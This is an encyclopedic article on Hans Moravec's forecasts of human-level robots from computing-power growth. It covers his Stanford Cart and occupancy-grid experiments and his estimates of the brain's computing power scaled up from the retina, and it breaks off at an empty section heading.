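# Hans Moravec's forecasts of human-level robots from the growth of computing power

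## What Moravec predicted and when

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who has spent some fifty years studying when machines will match people. He began in the 1970s as a doctoral student at Stanford University under John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). He then moved to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and later to Seegrid, a company that builds self-driving vehicles that navigate by camera. From 1976 on he published a series of dated forecasts. He based them all on the idea that AI mainly lacks computing power, and that the amount it needs can be roughly estimated.

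Moravec's adviser, McCarthy, disagreed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field was only waiting for some theoretical breakthroughs, which people joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec was then trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions through cameras. The laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to keep up with the pictures, and seeing is only part of what a brain does. The arrival date of thinking machines depends heavily on that of faster hardware if Moravec was right, but only a little if McCarthy was.

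### The method and its units

Moravec's forecasts follow a four-step method, which is easiest to see in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He starts with the retina, the nervous tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job fairly well, and estimates that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the same job. He scales this up to the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, and gets 100 trillion instructions per second. He then plots how much computing a fixed sum of money has bought since 1900 and extends the curve until that much computing power costs no more than a home computer. From that he infers when machines that behave like people could appear.

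Three of these steps concern hardware. The final inference also depends on someone having written the software by the time the hardware is cheap, or soon after.

Moravec usually measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. He estimated that a person doing general calculation manages less than one such step a second. Even at one step a second without rest, a person would need eleven and a half days to do what a 1-MIPS computer does in one second. Moravec also used teraops, or trillions of operations per second. One teraops equals a million MIPS, and the same person would need about 32,000 years to do what a one-teraops computer does in one second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December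 1997 at 1.5 teraops.

Writers today mostly measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s convert only roughly into MIPS, because many instructions involve no such arithmetic, and a single instruction on a modern chip can perform many of these operations.

Moravec's dates depend on price-performance, the amount of computing speed that a fixed sum buys. A date means little without a price, because national laboratories get a given amount of computing many years before home users do.

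### The forecasts

Moravec predicted dates for both brain-equivalent hardware and human-level machines, and much of the later confusion comes from conflating the two. Brain-equivalent hardware is a computer fast enough, by a given estimate, to do the work of a human brain, whether or not the software exists. A human-level machine performs as well as a person across tasks, so it needs the software too.

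Moravec made his main forecasts in two 1976 essays from his Stanford years, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (revised in 1978); in his first book, *Mind Children* (1988); in the 1998 paper; and in a magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, published in 1999 and again in 2008. The early essays use the PDP-10 as their yardstick. Most AI laboratories then depended on this computer, which ran at just under 1 MIPS.

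| Forecast | Computing required | Price of the machine | Date for brain-equivalent hardware | Date for a human-level machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | A million machines of roughly PDP-10 speed (40 trillion bits per second) | $1 million | About 1986 ("ten years") | No separate date |
| Moravec, 1978 version | The same | $1 million; a pocket calculator's price 15 years later | About 1988; about 2003 at the calculator's price | About 1988, if software keeps pace |
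| Moravec, 1988 | 10 teraops (10 million MIPS) | $10 million; $1,000 | Before 2010 at $10 million; by 2030 at $1,000 | About 2038 ("half a century") |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS (100 teraops) | About $1,000 | Before 2030 | Before 2050 |
| *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 and 2008 | 100 million MIPS | None given with the date | None given with the date | By 2040 |

### The forecasts of the 1970s, and how Moravec remembered them

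In an essay from May 1976, Moravec estimated that a human nervous system has about a million times the processing power of a PDP-10. He thought $1,000 would already buy a small computer not much slower than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the five after that. After this thousandfold drop, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, "putting human equivalence within reach". Much of the rest of the essay deals with how to wire a million processors together and program them, which suggests he did not think buying the hardware would be enough.

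In the 1978 version, Moravec briefly separated the two dates. He asked the reader to suppose that the hardware arrives in ten years and that software keeps pace, in which case machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in ten years. He gave thin support for the software half of the forecast, a parenthetical remark that programming should get easier because big computers are a great help to programmers. The interval had not shrunk since 1976, when it was also about ten years.

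In his 2004 account, Moravec remembered a requirement of about one trillion operations per second, which an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could have reached in about ten years for a few billion dollars. The 1976 essay instead gave figures of 40 trillion bits per second and one million dollars.

The two versions' figures for computing power are closer than they look. The essay's bits per second measure how many different states a machine can move into, not how many operations it performs. A million machines at just under 1 MIPS each would execute just under a trillion instructions per second, which is about what he remembered.

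The cost Moravec remembered, however, is several thousand times the printed one. He may have been thinking of the price of a million of the $1,000 computers in 1976, which would have been a billion dollars. He also dated his first write-up to 1974, and that draft may have had other figures. But the forecast to judge is the one in the 1976 text, which was bolder than the version he remembered because it required only a million dollars and some years of falling prices, not a program on the scale of Apollo. It failed badly. By the figures in Moravec's 1998 paper, a workstation of about 1 MIPS cost some $10,000 in the mid-1980s, so a million dollars bought around 100 MIPS, when the forecast needed nearly a million MIPS.

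Moravec's 2004 account also includes a forecast that is missing from the essays. He wrote that by the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would fund an Apollo program for AI. He then thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a big enough supercomputer in about 20 years, or around 2000. The only evidence for this forecast is his memory, which was imprecise about figures from the 1970s.

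### What the 2010 date meant

*Mind Children* is the book that made Moravec's forecasts famous, and its most quoted date is 2010. In it he raised the requirement to 10 teraops. If computing went on improving at its past rate, he wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed "before 2010", and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Both dates are for an amount of computing, and they differ because the two prices differ. (In 2004 he remembered the cheap machine as costing $10,000, by about 2020 or 2030. Here too the printed figure should stand.)

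*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) attacks the whole practice of dating AI by comparing computers with brains. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is now the usual name for human-level AI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher on the risks of advanced AI. His essay is an invented dialogue in which, near the beginning, a character called Moravec projects human-level AI for about 2010. The character's words are Yudkowsky's and do not come from the book. If the date were Moravec's, he would be an early and clear failure of the practice, because no such machine existed by 2010. An index page on *Hans Moravec* preserves a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten that repeats the date as fact.

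Several readers objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thought Yudkowsky's reading was uncharitable and probably mistaken, and pointed to the sentence about the two prices. His own impression was that Moravec expected transformative effects from AI somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, skimmed the book and found predictions of brain-equivalent power in a personal computer within forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty, but no earlier or more precise date. The pseudonymous essayist gwern made a related point about the 1998 paper, in which Moravec treats cheap hardware as something research needs before it can properly start, but does not commit to how long the research will then take.

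Yudkowsky replied that the paper came ten years after the book, and that Moravec might have quietly repaired his argument as his earlier date began to look unlikely. That is a fair objection to using the 1998 paper as evidence of what he thought in 1988, but the book is clear enough by itself. The heading over the relevant pages puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. Two pages later, Moravec describes the robot that will work beside people "in half a century". He thought its reasoning should be far better than a person's, but its perception and movement would probably be only comparable to ours. He would hardly have written that about a robot of 2038 if he had expected human-level machines in 2010.

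One argument for Yudkowsky's reading is that Moravec's own reasoning should have led him to it. If computing power is what AI lacks, the first computer with enough of it should suffice, and $10 million is a small price for the first artificial mind. But Moravec argued in the 1998 paper that nobody would tie up a rare supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive real ones are available and the computer is needed for scientific work that nothing else can handle. He thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which he put at about $1,000 for the "brain". There is some evidence that he already thought this way when he wrote the book, since in 2004 he recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely to him. The economic argument is open to doubt, but it explains why he could predict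 a powerful enough supercomputer before 2010 and still expect the human-level machine decades later.

Moravec's 1988 forecast for 2010 was for hardware at a given price, 10 trillion operations per second for $10 million, and it came true six years early. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran at over 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $6 million. Benchmarks of that kind do not convert exactly into the operations he had in mind in 1988, but the machine was well under his price.

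### From 2030 to 2040

Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised the requirement tenfold again, to 100 million MIPS, after changing how he scaled up from the retina. His date for a $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030. He later explained that new data showed computing costs had begun to fall faster, which happened to offset the higher requirement. The steadiness of the 2030 date is therefore weak evidence in its favor, since correcting only one of the two numbers would have moved the date by years.

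Moravec's dates for a human-level machine range from 1986 to about 2040, but they held fairly steady after 1988. The half-century forecast in *Mind Children* ends in 2038. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) again looked ahead over a half-century of growing computer power, to 2041. In 1998 he thought humanlike robots possible before the middle of the next century. In *Rise of the Robots* he settled on 2040 for "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being". Nearly all of the delay, about fifty years, was added between the Stanford essays and the first book. In those years he gave up the idea that someone would build a giant computer for AI and began to wait for a cheap one. He also stopped assuming that the software would be ready as soon as the hardware was. By 1999 he was allowing ten years or more between a powerful enough home computer and a robot with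 a human mind.

According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article on an interview with Moravec at 77, he considers AI to be broadly on the track he laid out and thinks the rest will not take long. The one serious misjudgment he admitted was about software. He had expected people to build advanced AI from modules, programming each function separately. He did not foresee neural networks that learn their abilities from data, or that they would so soon pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be taken for a person in conversation.

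## Robot experiments on how much computing vision takes

For most of the 1970s Moravec worked on a robot called the Stanford Cart. It needed minutes of computing before every short move, which gave him his first measure of how much computing vision takes. Later robots gave him more measures, and in 1998 he arranged them on a scale from 1 to 10,000 MIPS. His estimates for the brain draw on the same experience of writing vision programs, so their quality depends partly on what these robots showed.

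### How the Stanford Cart found its way

The Cart was an electric vehicle about the size of a card table. Its only sensor was a television camera, and a radio link connected it to a mainframe computer that did all the processing. Engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s to study how people might steer a lunar rover from Earth, as Moravec recounted in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot* (1980). A graduate student, Rod Schmidt, then wrote a program that drove the Cart along a white line. The program worked only occasionally, but it still strained the laboratory's computer.

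Moravec's own first driving program kept the Cart straight on a road by tracking points on the horizon, and needed at most 15 seconds for each move. Avoiding obstacles was much harder, because the program had to work out how far away things were, which it could do only by comparing views from different places. Moravec first tried to get these views from the Cart's forward motion, but false matches between pictures led the program to a wrong answer in 10 to 20 percent of moves, far too often for a journey of tens of moves. Around this time, he noticed that the small lizards he was keeping swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He put the camera on a motorized track so that it could move from side to side too.

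*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes the cycle that the program repeated. At each stop the camera slid along a 52-centimeter track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimeters apart. In the middle picture, a routine called the interest operator chose about 30 small patches that would be easy to find again. It compared neighboring pixels in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals), added up the squared differences in each direction, and scored the patch by the smallest of the four totals. A blank wall scores low because its pixels differ little in any direction, and a straight edge scores low because its pixels differ little along the edge. Corners and other detailed spots score high because their pixels differ in all four directions.

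A second routine, the correlator, looked for each patch in the other eight pictures. To save time, it first found the best match in copies shrunk sixteenfold in each direction, to about 15 by 16 pixels. It then searched only the matching area in a copy twice as sharp, and repeated this until it reached the full picture.

Nearby objects shift more than distant ones when the camera moves, and the distance is inversely proportional to the shift. Nine pictures make 36 pairs, so the program had up to 36 estimates of the distance to each patch. It represented each estimate as a bell curve, narrow if the two pictures came from far apart on the track and wide if they came from close together. It then added the curves and took the highest peak as the distance. Correct matches gave similar distances while false ones scattered, so two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough.

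To plan a route, the program drew the obstacles as circles on a map of the floor and looked for the shortest path between them. The Cart then rolled about three quarters of a meter. Its motors were accurate only to about 20 percent at best, so the program also had to compute where the Cart had ended up. It took nine new pictures, searched for the old patches in them, threw out any whose distances from the others had changed, and calculated the Cart's movement from the rest.

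### Five hours for 20 meters

Each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes, so the Cart moved 3 to 5 meters an hour. In the last week before the laboratory moved out of its building in 1979, Moravec recorded three full runs of about 20 meters and two short failures.

The two long indoor runs went almost perfectly. In one, the Cart steered around a chair and two cardboard obstacles before it reached a cluttered wall. In the other, it was lining up with a gap barely wide enough for it when Moravec had to stop because the battery was running down and other people were using the computer. The outdoor run went worse. The program kept underestimating how far the Cart had moved, so the same obstacles appeared twice on its map and blocked a clear path. Moravec restarted the program, and the Cart hit a cardboard icosahedron (a solid with twenty faces), which he then moved out of the way by hand. Both short runs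 failed because the program never detected a cardboard tree. The program always detected chairs but missed the white cardboard shapes about half the time, because their smooth surfaces gave the interest operator nothing to pick out.

*Superhumanism*, a magazine profile by Platt, quotes Moravec as saying that the robot took five hours to travel 90 feet, an often repeated figure, and reached its goal three times out of four. The five hours agree with the thesis, but 90 feet (27 meters) is too far, since the courses were about 20 meters (65 feet) long. The camera's battery lasted five hours at most, so even at top speed the Cart could not have gone more than 25 meters on a charge. The success rate does not fit the five recorded runs either, of which two went well, one needed help and two failed. Moravec may have been counting tests he did not record.

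### What the slowness cost

The figure of fifteen minutes per meter overstates how much computing vision needs. Moravec divided the time into three roughly equal parts. The program spent the first five minutes getting usable pictures from a poor digitizer. To make one good image, it captured 30 bad ones, compared them, and averaged those that agreed. It spent the next five minutes choosing and matching patches, and the last five on the map, the route and diagrams of its own workings.

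The speed of the computer is uncertain too. Stanford University's *Stanford Cart* puts it at about 2.5 MIPS, while Carnegie Mellon University's *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)* gives 1 MIPS in its title. If a step took ten minutes, it required between 600 million and 1.5 billion instructions. A robot that did the same work once a second would need about 600 to 1,500 MIPS. Moravec used this kind of reasoning for the upper part of his 1998 scale.

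The program's slowness also held back the research. In the 1978 version of his essay on machine intelligence, Moravec explained that the program needed several minutes for each picture. The effect of a change often showed only after tens of pictures, so one test took hours. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, and a typical test would have taken days or weeks. One idea was to take pictures more often than every two feet. He thought this was almost certain to help, and it would have needed very little new programming.

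By 1979 Moravec could get enough time on the shared computer only on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings. The complete system was ready only two weeks before the move, and he spent the first week fixing bugs. The system's slowness caused some of the errors he was trying to study. Outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a meter between stops, and the interest operator tended to select their sharp edges.

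These results partly support Moravec against McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough. But when Moravec reviewed the failures, he found that most had simple fixes. In every collision, the program had correctly located some points on the obstacle, then discarded them because it failed to find them again after the next move. Keeping those points for route planning would have prevented the collisions. He called the other main fault, errors in the Cart's position, more or less a trivial bug. The program already had a rough prediction of where each move would take the Cart, but did not use it when deciding which matches to discard. When he added the prediction and ran the outdoor pictures through the program again, nearly all the position errors disappeared. Neither fix needed a faster computer, though a faster one would have let him find them sooner.

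### Occupancy grids

At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec built new robots and made the old approach about ten times as fast and ten times as accurate. He told Platt that the robots still failed suddenly. If a few false readings happened to agree, the program could assign high confidence to a wrong result, and the robot would drive into a wall.

A cheap sonar rangefinder, which Polaroid had developed to focus its cameras, led Moravec to a better method. It detected obstacles well, but its beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo gave an object's distance without its direction. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* describes the solution, mapping places instead of objects. An occupancy grid divides the floor into cells, and each cell holds a number for how likely it is that something is there. Every reading adjusts the numbers up or down, and the program never has to decide early on what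 any one reading means. In *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* (1988), Moravec traced the idea to the Cart, whose most error-tolerant step had been adding up 36 distance estimates. The grid applied the same principle to the whole room.

The 1988 paper gives formulas for updating a cell's value. If a cell has the value C and a new reading is evidence of strength P that the cell is occupied, the new value is C + P − C × P. If the reading is evidence of strength P that the cell is empty, the new value is C × (1 − P).

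Suppose every cell starts at 0.125, roughly the value Moravec's group used for unknown places. A sonar echo shows that an object lies somewhere along an arc of five cells. The program can't tell which cell holds it, so it gives each a strength of 0.2, and all five rise to 0.30. The robot then moves and takes a second reading from the side. The new arc crosses the old one in a single cell, and the other four lie in the space the second beam passed through without an echo. The shared cell rises to 0.30 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44. If the evidence that the other four are empty has a strength of 0.7, they fall to 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two readings together single out one cell, which neither could do alone, and further readings will raise or lower its value.

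Robots that used these maps ran for hours around long routes, through clutter and with people moving around them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)* reports about one failure every 1,000 meters, whereas the Cart lost its way about every 20 meters, according to the university's page on it. The grid robots had about 20 times the Cart's computing power, but they also had a different sensor and an easier task, since a flat map leaves out height. Speeding up the old method tenfold had not stopped its sudden failures. Much of the gain in reliability must therefore have come from the new method.

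A flat map misses table tops and stairs, and one sonar map of a corridor can look much like another. A three-dimensional grid avoids this but holds about a thousand times as much data, which for years seemed far too much to compute. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, recalled that in 1992 he found economies of scale and other tricks that cut the computation a hundredfold. By 1996 he had a test program that mapped a room from pairs of camera images, down to about a centimeter. By 2003 an ordinary 1,000-MIPS personal computer running the program could process more than one glimpse a second. Each glimpse gave about 10,000 distances, enough for a robot to move indoors at a slow walk.

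According to Moravec, the computing power that a fixed sum could buy doubled every year in the 1990s. At that rate, the hundredfold reduction in computation he found in one year matched nearly seven years of hardware improvement.

The newer program also extracted far more information from its images. *Sparse map from Cart in 1979, Dense grid from Crayfish in 1997* (Moravec, 1998) compares two maps, each made from about forty images. The Cart's map shows scattered points, while the later one fills in the space. Any estimate of the computing needed to see a room therefore depends on how much of the room the robot has to see.

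### Navlab 5 and Seegrid's tuggers

Roads are simpler for a robot to navigate than rooms in one respect, because a car mostly has to find where the lane goes. In 1995, Navlab 5, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States from Washington, D.C., to San Diego. According to *Rise of the Robots*, it drove itself more than 95 percent of the time, with a system built around a 25-MIPS laptop. However, the computer only steered, while researchers on board worked the throttle and brake. The trip shows that a very modest computer could keep a car in its lane on a highway for most of a continent. It does not show how much computing driving takes as a whole, because driving also requires reacting to traffic, and people handled the hardest few percent of the steering.

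Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid in 2003 to commercialize Moravec's three-dimensional grids. By late 2007 the company had sold its first dozen robots, "tuggers" that pull loads through warehouses and factories. After a person leads a tugger along a route once, it can repeat the trip without wires or markers. Four wide-angle cameras take about one glimpse a second. From each glimpse the software picks a few thousand distinctive patches, a hundred times as many as the Cart used, and estimates their positions. During the first trip it merges them into a chain of grid maps covering a 30-meter "tunnel" around the route, and on later trips it compares new glimpses with those maps. The computers ran at about 5,000 MIPS.

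The tuggers are stronger evidence than the Cart or the 1996 test program because they had to satisfy paying customers. In Moravec's experience, customers wanted about six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot. But a tugger repeats a route that someone has shown it, which is easier than finding its own way through an unfamiliar building.

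### The 1998 scale from 1 to 10,000 MIPS

In the 1998 paper, Moravec summarized thirty years of computer vision as a progression in which every tenfold increase in computer speed makes a harder task possible.

| Speed | Visual task | Moravec's examples | How fast the examples ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Following a white line or spot | Simple tracking programs | Fast enough for use |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex gray patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans | Fast enough for use |
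| 100 MIPS | Following roads | Long Navlab trips | Fast enough for use |
| 1,000 MIPS | Rough awareness of space in three dimensions | Stereo vision programs, including his own | Slower in 1998; fast enough by 2003 |
| 10,000 MIPS | Finding objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts from a bin, and detailed stereo vision | About an hour at 10 MIPS |

The paper's first three estimates are based on machines that did the task at the required speed, but they are still rough. For example, the paper cites Navlab and puts road following at 100 MIPS, but the laptop used on the cross-country drive had only 25 MIPS.

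Moravec's 1998 prediction for 1,000-MIPS computers was a good one. Five years later, his own program was running on computers of that speed at about the rate he had expected.

The highest figure, 10,000 MIPS, comes from a calculation. A computer running at 10 MIPS executes 36 billion instructions in an hour, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would finish in 3.6 seconds. That is quick enough for a robot sorting parts, though a person takes in a cluttered table much faster. Moravec wrote that the data fades at this point, because research careers are too short and computer memories too small for much more elaborate experiments. He thought a human brain was equivalent to 100 million MIPS, which is 10,000 times the highest figure, and no experiment tested the range between the two.

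Scaling up a slow program assumes that a faster computer speeds up all of it. That assumption failed for FIDO, the program that succeeded the Cart at Carnegie Mellon. *Implementation and Performance of a Complex Vision System on a Systolic Array* (Clune, Crisman and colleagues, 1987) describes moving FIDO from an ordinary workstation, where each step took 8.5 seconds, to a machine with a special array of processors capable of 100 million arithmetic operations a second. A step still took 4.8 seconds, because the array handled only the basic image routines and the rest of the program still ran on conventional processors.

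### Better methods and harder jobs

FIDO also shows how much the computing time for a task can fall without a faster computer. The Cart's program needed 15 minutes a step. FIDO, its successor, needed only 30 to 35 seconds on a VAX, a computer that Moravec had expected to bring little or no gain in speed. Better cameras and digitizers let FIDO use two pictures at each stop instead of nine, and its designers replaced the route planner with a faster one. FIDO's indoor robot moved only half a meter per step, so the time per meter fell about fifteenfold, or about tenfold if we leave out the time the Cart lost to its digitizer. Together with the hundredfold saving of 1992, this means that a task may need less computing than the best program written so far uses.

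Useful vision needs more computing as a robot gets closer to real use. Moravec's own estimates for a robot that finds its way around unfamiliar places rose twentyfold in little more than a decade. He told Platt in the 1990s that 500 MIPS would be enough. In 2003 he estimated that about 1,000 MIPS would guide such robots reliably. The 2008 version of *Rise of the Robots* repeats that statement almost word for word, but with 10,000 MIPS. By then Moravec had a company selling robots and knew much more about what customers meant by "reliable".

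These two effects work in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show that they cancel out. The programs also differed in kind across the levels of computing power. Moravec noted that at 1 MIPS the best results came from finely handcrafted code, while programs at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. Vision programs that learn nearly everything from examples differ even more from the ones he measured, so their computing requirements have to be measured separately.

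The ladder is best read as a record of what hand-written vision programs, some with learned settings, could do on the computers of their day. It is good evidence that 1 MIPS was far too little for a robot to navigate a room by sight at a useful speed, but it doesn't measure how much computing human eyesight takes. Moravec estimated that from the retina. His conversion, however, uses a figure of about 100 instructions for detecting one edge, which comes from the same hand-written programs.

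## Calculations from the retina to the whole brain

Moravec published four calculations of the human brain's computing power: two in 1976, one in 1988 and one in 1998. One of the 1976 calculations is based on how fast neurons (nerve cells) can switch. The other three start from the number of steps a computer needs to find an edge in a picture and scale that up to the whole brain.

### The 1976 estimate from vision

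In 1976 Moravec began with the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain through about a million fibers. He treated each fiber as one pixel, or picture point. The neurons near the eye apply simple operations to the picture, such as subtracting the average brightness of the neighborhood so that edges stand out. By his estimate, the part of the cortex that handles sight is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation, so it has room for a thousand of them. The eye can process about ten images a second. The visual system therefore performs:

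1,000,000 pixels × 1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10 billion pixel operations a second

Moravec then worked out the same figure for the PDP-10. A tightly hand-coded program for one simple operation took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million-pixel picture is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. The computer therefore performs 6,250 pixel operations a second, which makes it 1.6 million times slower than the visual system.

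Moravec cut this estimate to 100,000, because a program may not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He gave no measurement to support this tenfold reduction. He also pointed out that the number depends on how people write the programs. In Lisp, the usual language of AI research, the same work would take 10 to 100 times as many machines. If engineers took the PDP-10s apart and rewired their components for the job, they would need far fewer.

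The 100,000 machines cover only sight. To reach the whole nervous system, Moravec used a different calculation.

### The 1976 estimate from changes of state

Moravec wanted a measure of computing power that would apply to both brains and computers. He took it from information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver learns from a message. In his view, a device does more computing the harder it is to predict its next state. A stationary rock does little because anyone can predict what it will do next. If a device can move into any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its computing power is log₂(N) / t bits per second.

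In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 32 instructions, using one of 16 registers and one of 262,144 memory locations. These choices amount to 5, 4 and 18 bits, which add up to 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. This total overstates the machine's power, because many sequences of instructions give the same result when reordered. Moravec corrected for that and got 8.5 million bits per second.

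Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. That is 40 trillion bits per second. He called this about a million times the maximum power of the PDP-10 and based his 1976 forecast on that ratio. His own numbers give a larger ratio, 1.5 million with the uncorrected figure for the computer and 4.7 million with the corrected one.

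The correction is also one-sided, because Moravec reduced the computer's figure for predictable behavior but left the brain's at its maximum. A neuron reaches that maximum only if it is as likely to fire as not in every millisecond, which means about 500 spikes (nerve pulses) a second. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on brain computation for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) uses average rates of 0.1 to 1 spike a second. At one spike a second, Moravec's formula gives a neuron about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. His 40 billion neurons would then match about 50,000 PDP-10s. But in the first part of the same essay, Moravec gives animals of roughly human intelligence 100 billion neurons, and that figure would make the total two and a half times as large.

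The choice of what to count as a state matters even more. Moravec counted states by individual neurons in the brain but by whole instructions in the computer. He estimated that a processor built of 100,000 switching devices would have a potential of a trillion bits per second if engineers could rewire it for each task. By that measure, the brain is only 40 times as powerful as the computer. He acknowledged this and attributed much of the gap to the many layers of interpretation in a general-purpose machine. But a measure that can rate the brain as either 40 or several million times as powerful as the same computer can't establish how much computing a brain does.

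### Whether the two estimates support each other

One calculation relies on the optic nerve, the thickness of the cortex and the running time of a program, and the other on the number of neurons and the format of the PDP-10's instructions. Neither uses a number from the other, so any agreement between them is not circular.

The 100,000 machines are for sight and the million are for the whole nervous system, so the two estimates are consistent only if sight takes up about a tenth of the total, a share Moravec does not justify in the essay. Without the tenfold discount, sight alone would need 1.6 million machines, more than he allowed for the whole nervous system. Both calculations assume that evolution uses neurons efficiently, which he supported with studies of small nervous systems such as the sea slug's. Either result could easily change by a factor of ten, so their rough agreement is weak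 evidence that they are right.

### The retina conversion

By the mid-1980s Moravec had dropped the count of switching operations and started from the retina instead, which he thought a more careful method.

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes the retina as a paper-thin layer of tissue with about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensing cells pass signals through three kinds of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose outgoing fibers form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers a small patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either between neighboring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). Each patch yields about ten such detections a second. In Moravec's experience, a vision program needs about 100 instructions for one:

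1,000,000 patches × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The figure of 100 instructions fits Moravec's data from the 1970s. A PDP-10 that ran at just under 1 MIPS and took 10 seconds to process 65,536 pixels used about 150 instructions per pixel. His 1976 estimate from vision already included the whole retina conversion. Applying a single layer of simple operations to a million pixels ten times a second, at 150 instructions per pixel, takes 1,500 MIPS. His figure for the retina therefore hardly changed in twenty years, and his later estimates for the brain rose because he multiplied it by a larger number.

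Moravec's inputs could reasonably be different, and mostly higher. People cannot tell separate images apart at more than about ten a second, but as he acknowledged in *Mind Children*, they can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. He also gave different figures for the number of instructions each detection takes, "at least" 100 in *Rise of the Robots* and "a few hundred" in a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. At 300 instructions per detection and 50 detections a second for each point in the image, matching the retina would take 15,000 MIPS.

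The conversion also assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, or at least that anything else it does takes little computation. Neuroscientists have since found that it does much more. Gollisch and Meister (2010) describe ganglion cells that respond to motion in some directions but not in certain others. According to Carlsmith's report, the retina can also anticipate the path of a moving object, signal when an expected flash does not appear, and suppress vision while the eye jumps. Its sensitivity adjusts to changes in lighting and, as *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* explains, to contrast and to more complex patterns in space and time.

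These discoveries make 1,000 MIPS an underestimate, but it is hard to know by how much. The optic nerve has only about a million fibers, so the extra functions increase the computing needed for each signal more than they increase the number of signals. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. Recent neural networks that predict the exact firing of ganglion cells need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated, but Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the functions Moravec left out made that much difference. Predicting every spike is harder than finding edges, and nobody has tried very hard to make those networks small.

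### From 10 million MIPS to 100 million

In 1988 Moravec multiplied the retina's billion operations a second by 10,000 to get 10 trillion (10 million MIPS) for the brain. In 1991 he gave the same ratio, equating the retina with one Cray 2, then a leading supercomputer, and the brain with ten thousand.

Moravec later recalled that he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but that cannot fully explain his factor of 10,000. The brain's 100 billion neurons are 1,000 times the retina's 100 million, and a factor of 1,000 would have given 1 million MIPS. He may have chosen a larger factor because, as he wrote in *Mind Children*, the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average", so a simple count would overstate the retina's share of the brain. By volume, he put the brain at 100,000 times the size of the retina. His factor is ten times the neuron ratio and a tenth of the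 volume ratio, so it looks like a compromise.

In 1998 Moravec dropped the compromise and used volume alone, taking 1,500 cubic centimeters for the brain, which gave 100 million MIPS. This change accounts for the whole tenfold increase over his earlier estimate, and he had no new measurement of what neurons do.

The 1998 paper supports the result with the chess performance of the computer Deep Blue and with a calculation about memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Moravec observed that computers have generally had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, so 100 million megabytes would correspond to about 100 million MIPS.

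The memory calculation is weak support, because people buy computers in that proportion for their own convenience. With one megabyte per MIPS, a machine can run through its whole memory in about a second, which suits a person waiting for an answer. The proportion also varies widely. In Moravec's own example, the early Macintosh models all ran at half a MIPS but had between an eighth of a megabyte and four megabytes of memory, or from a quarter of a megabyte to eight megabytes per MIPS. A brain with 100 million megabytes and only 10 million MIPS would have ten megabytes per MIPS, barely outside that range, so we cannot use the comparison to decide whether the 1988 or the 1998 estimate is better.

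### The size of the retina

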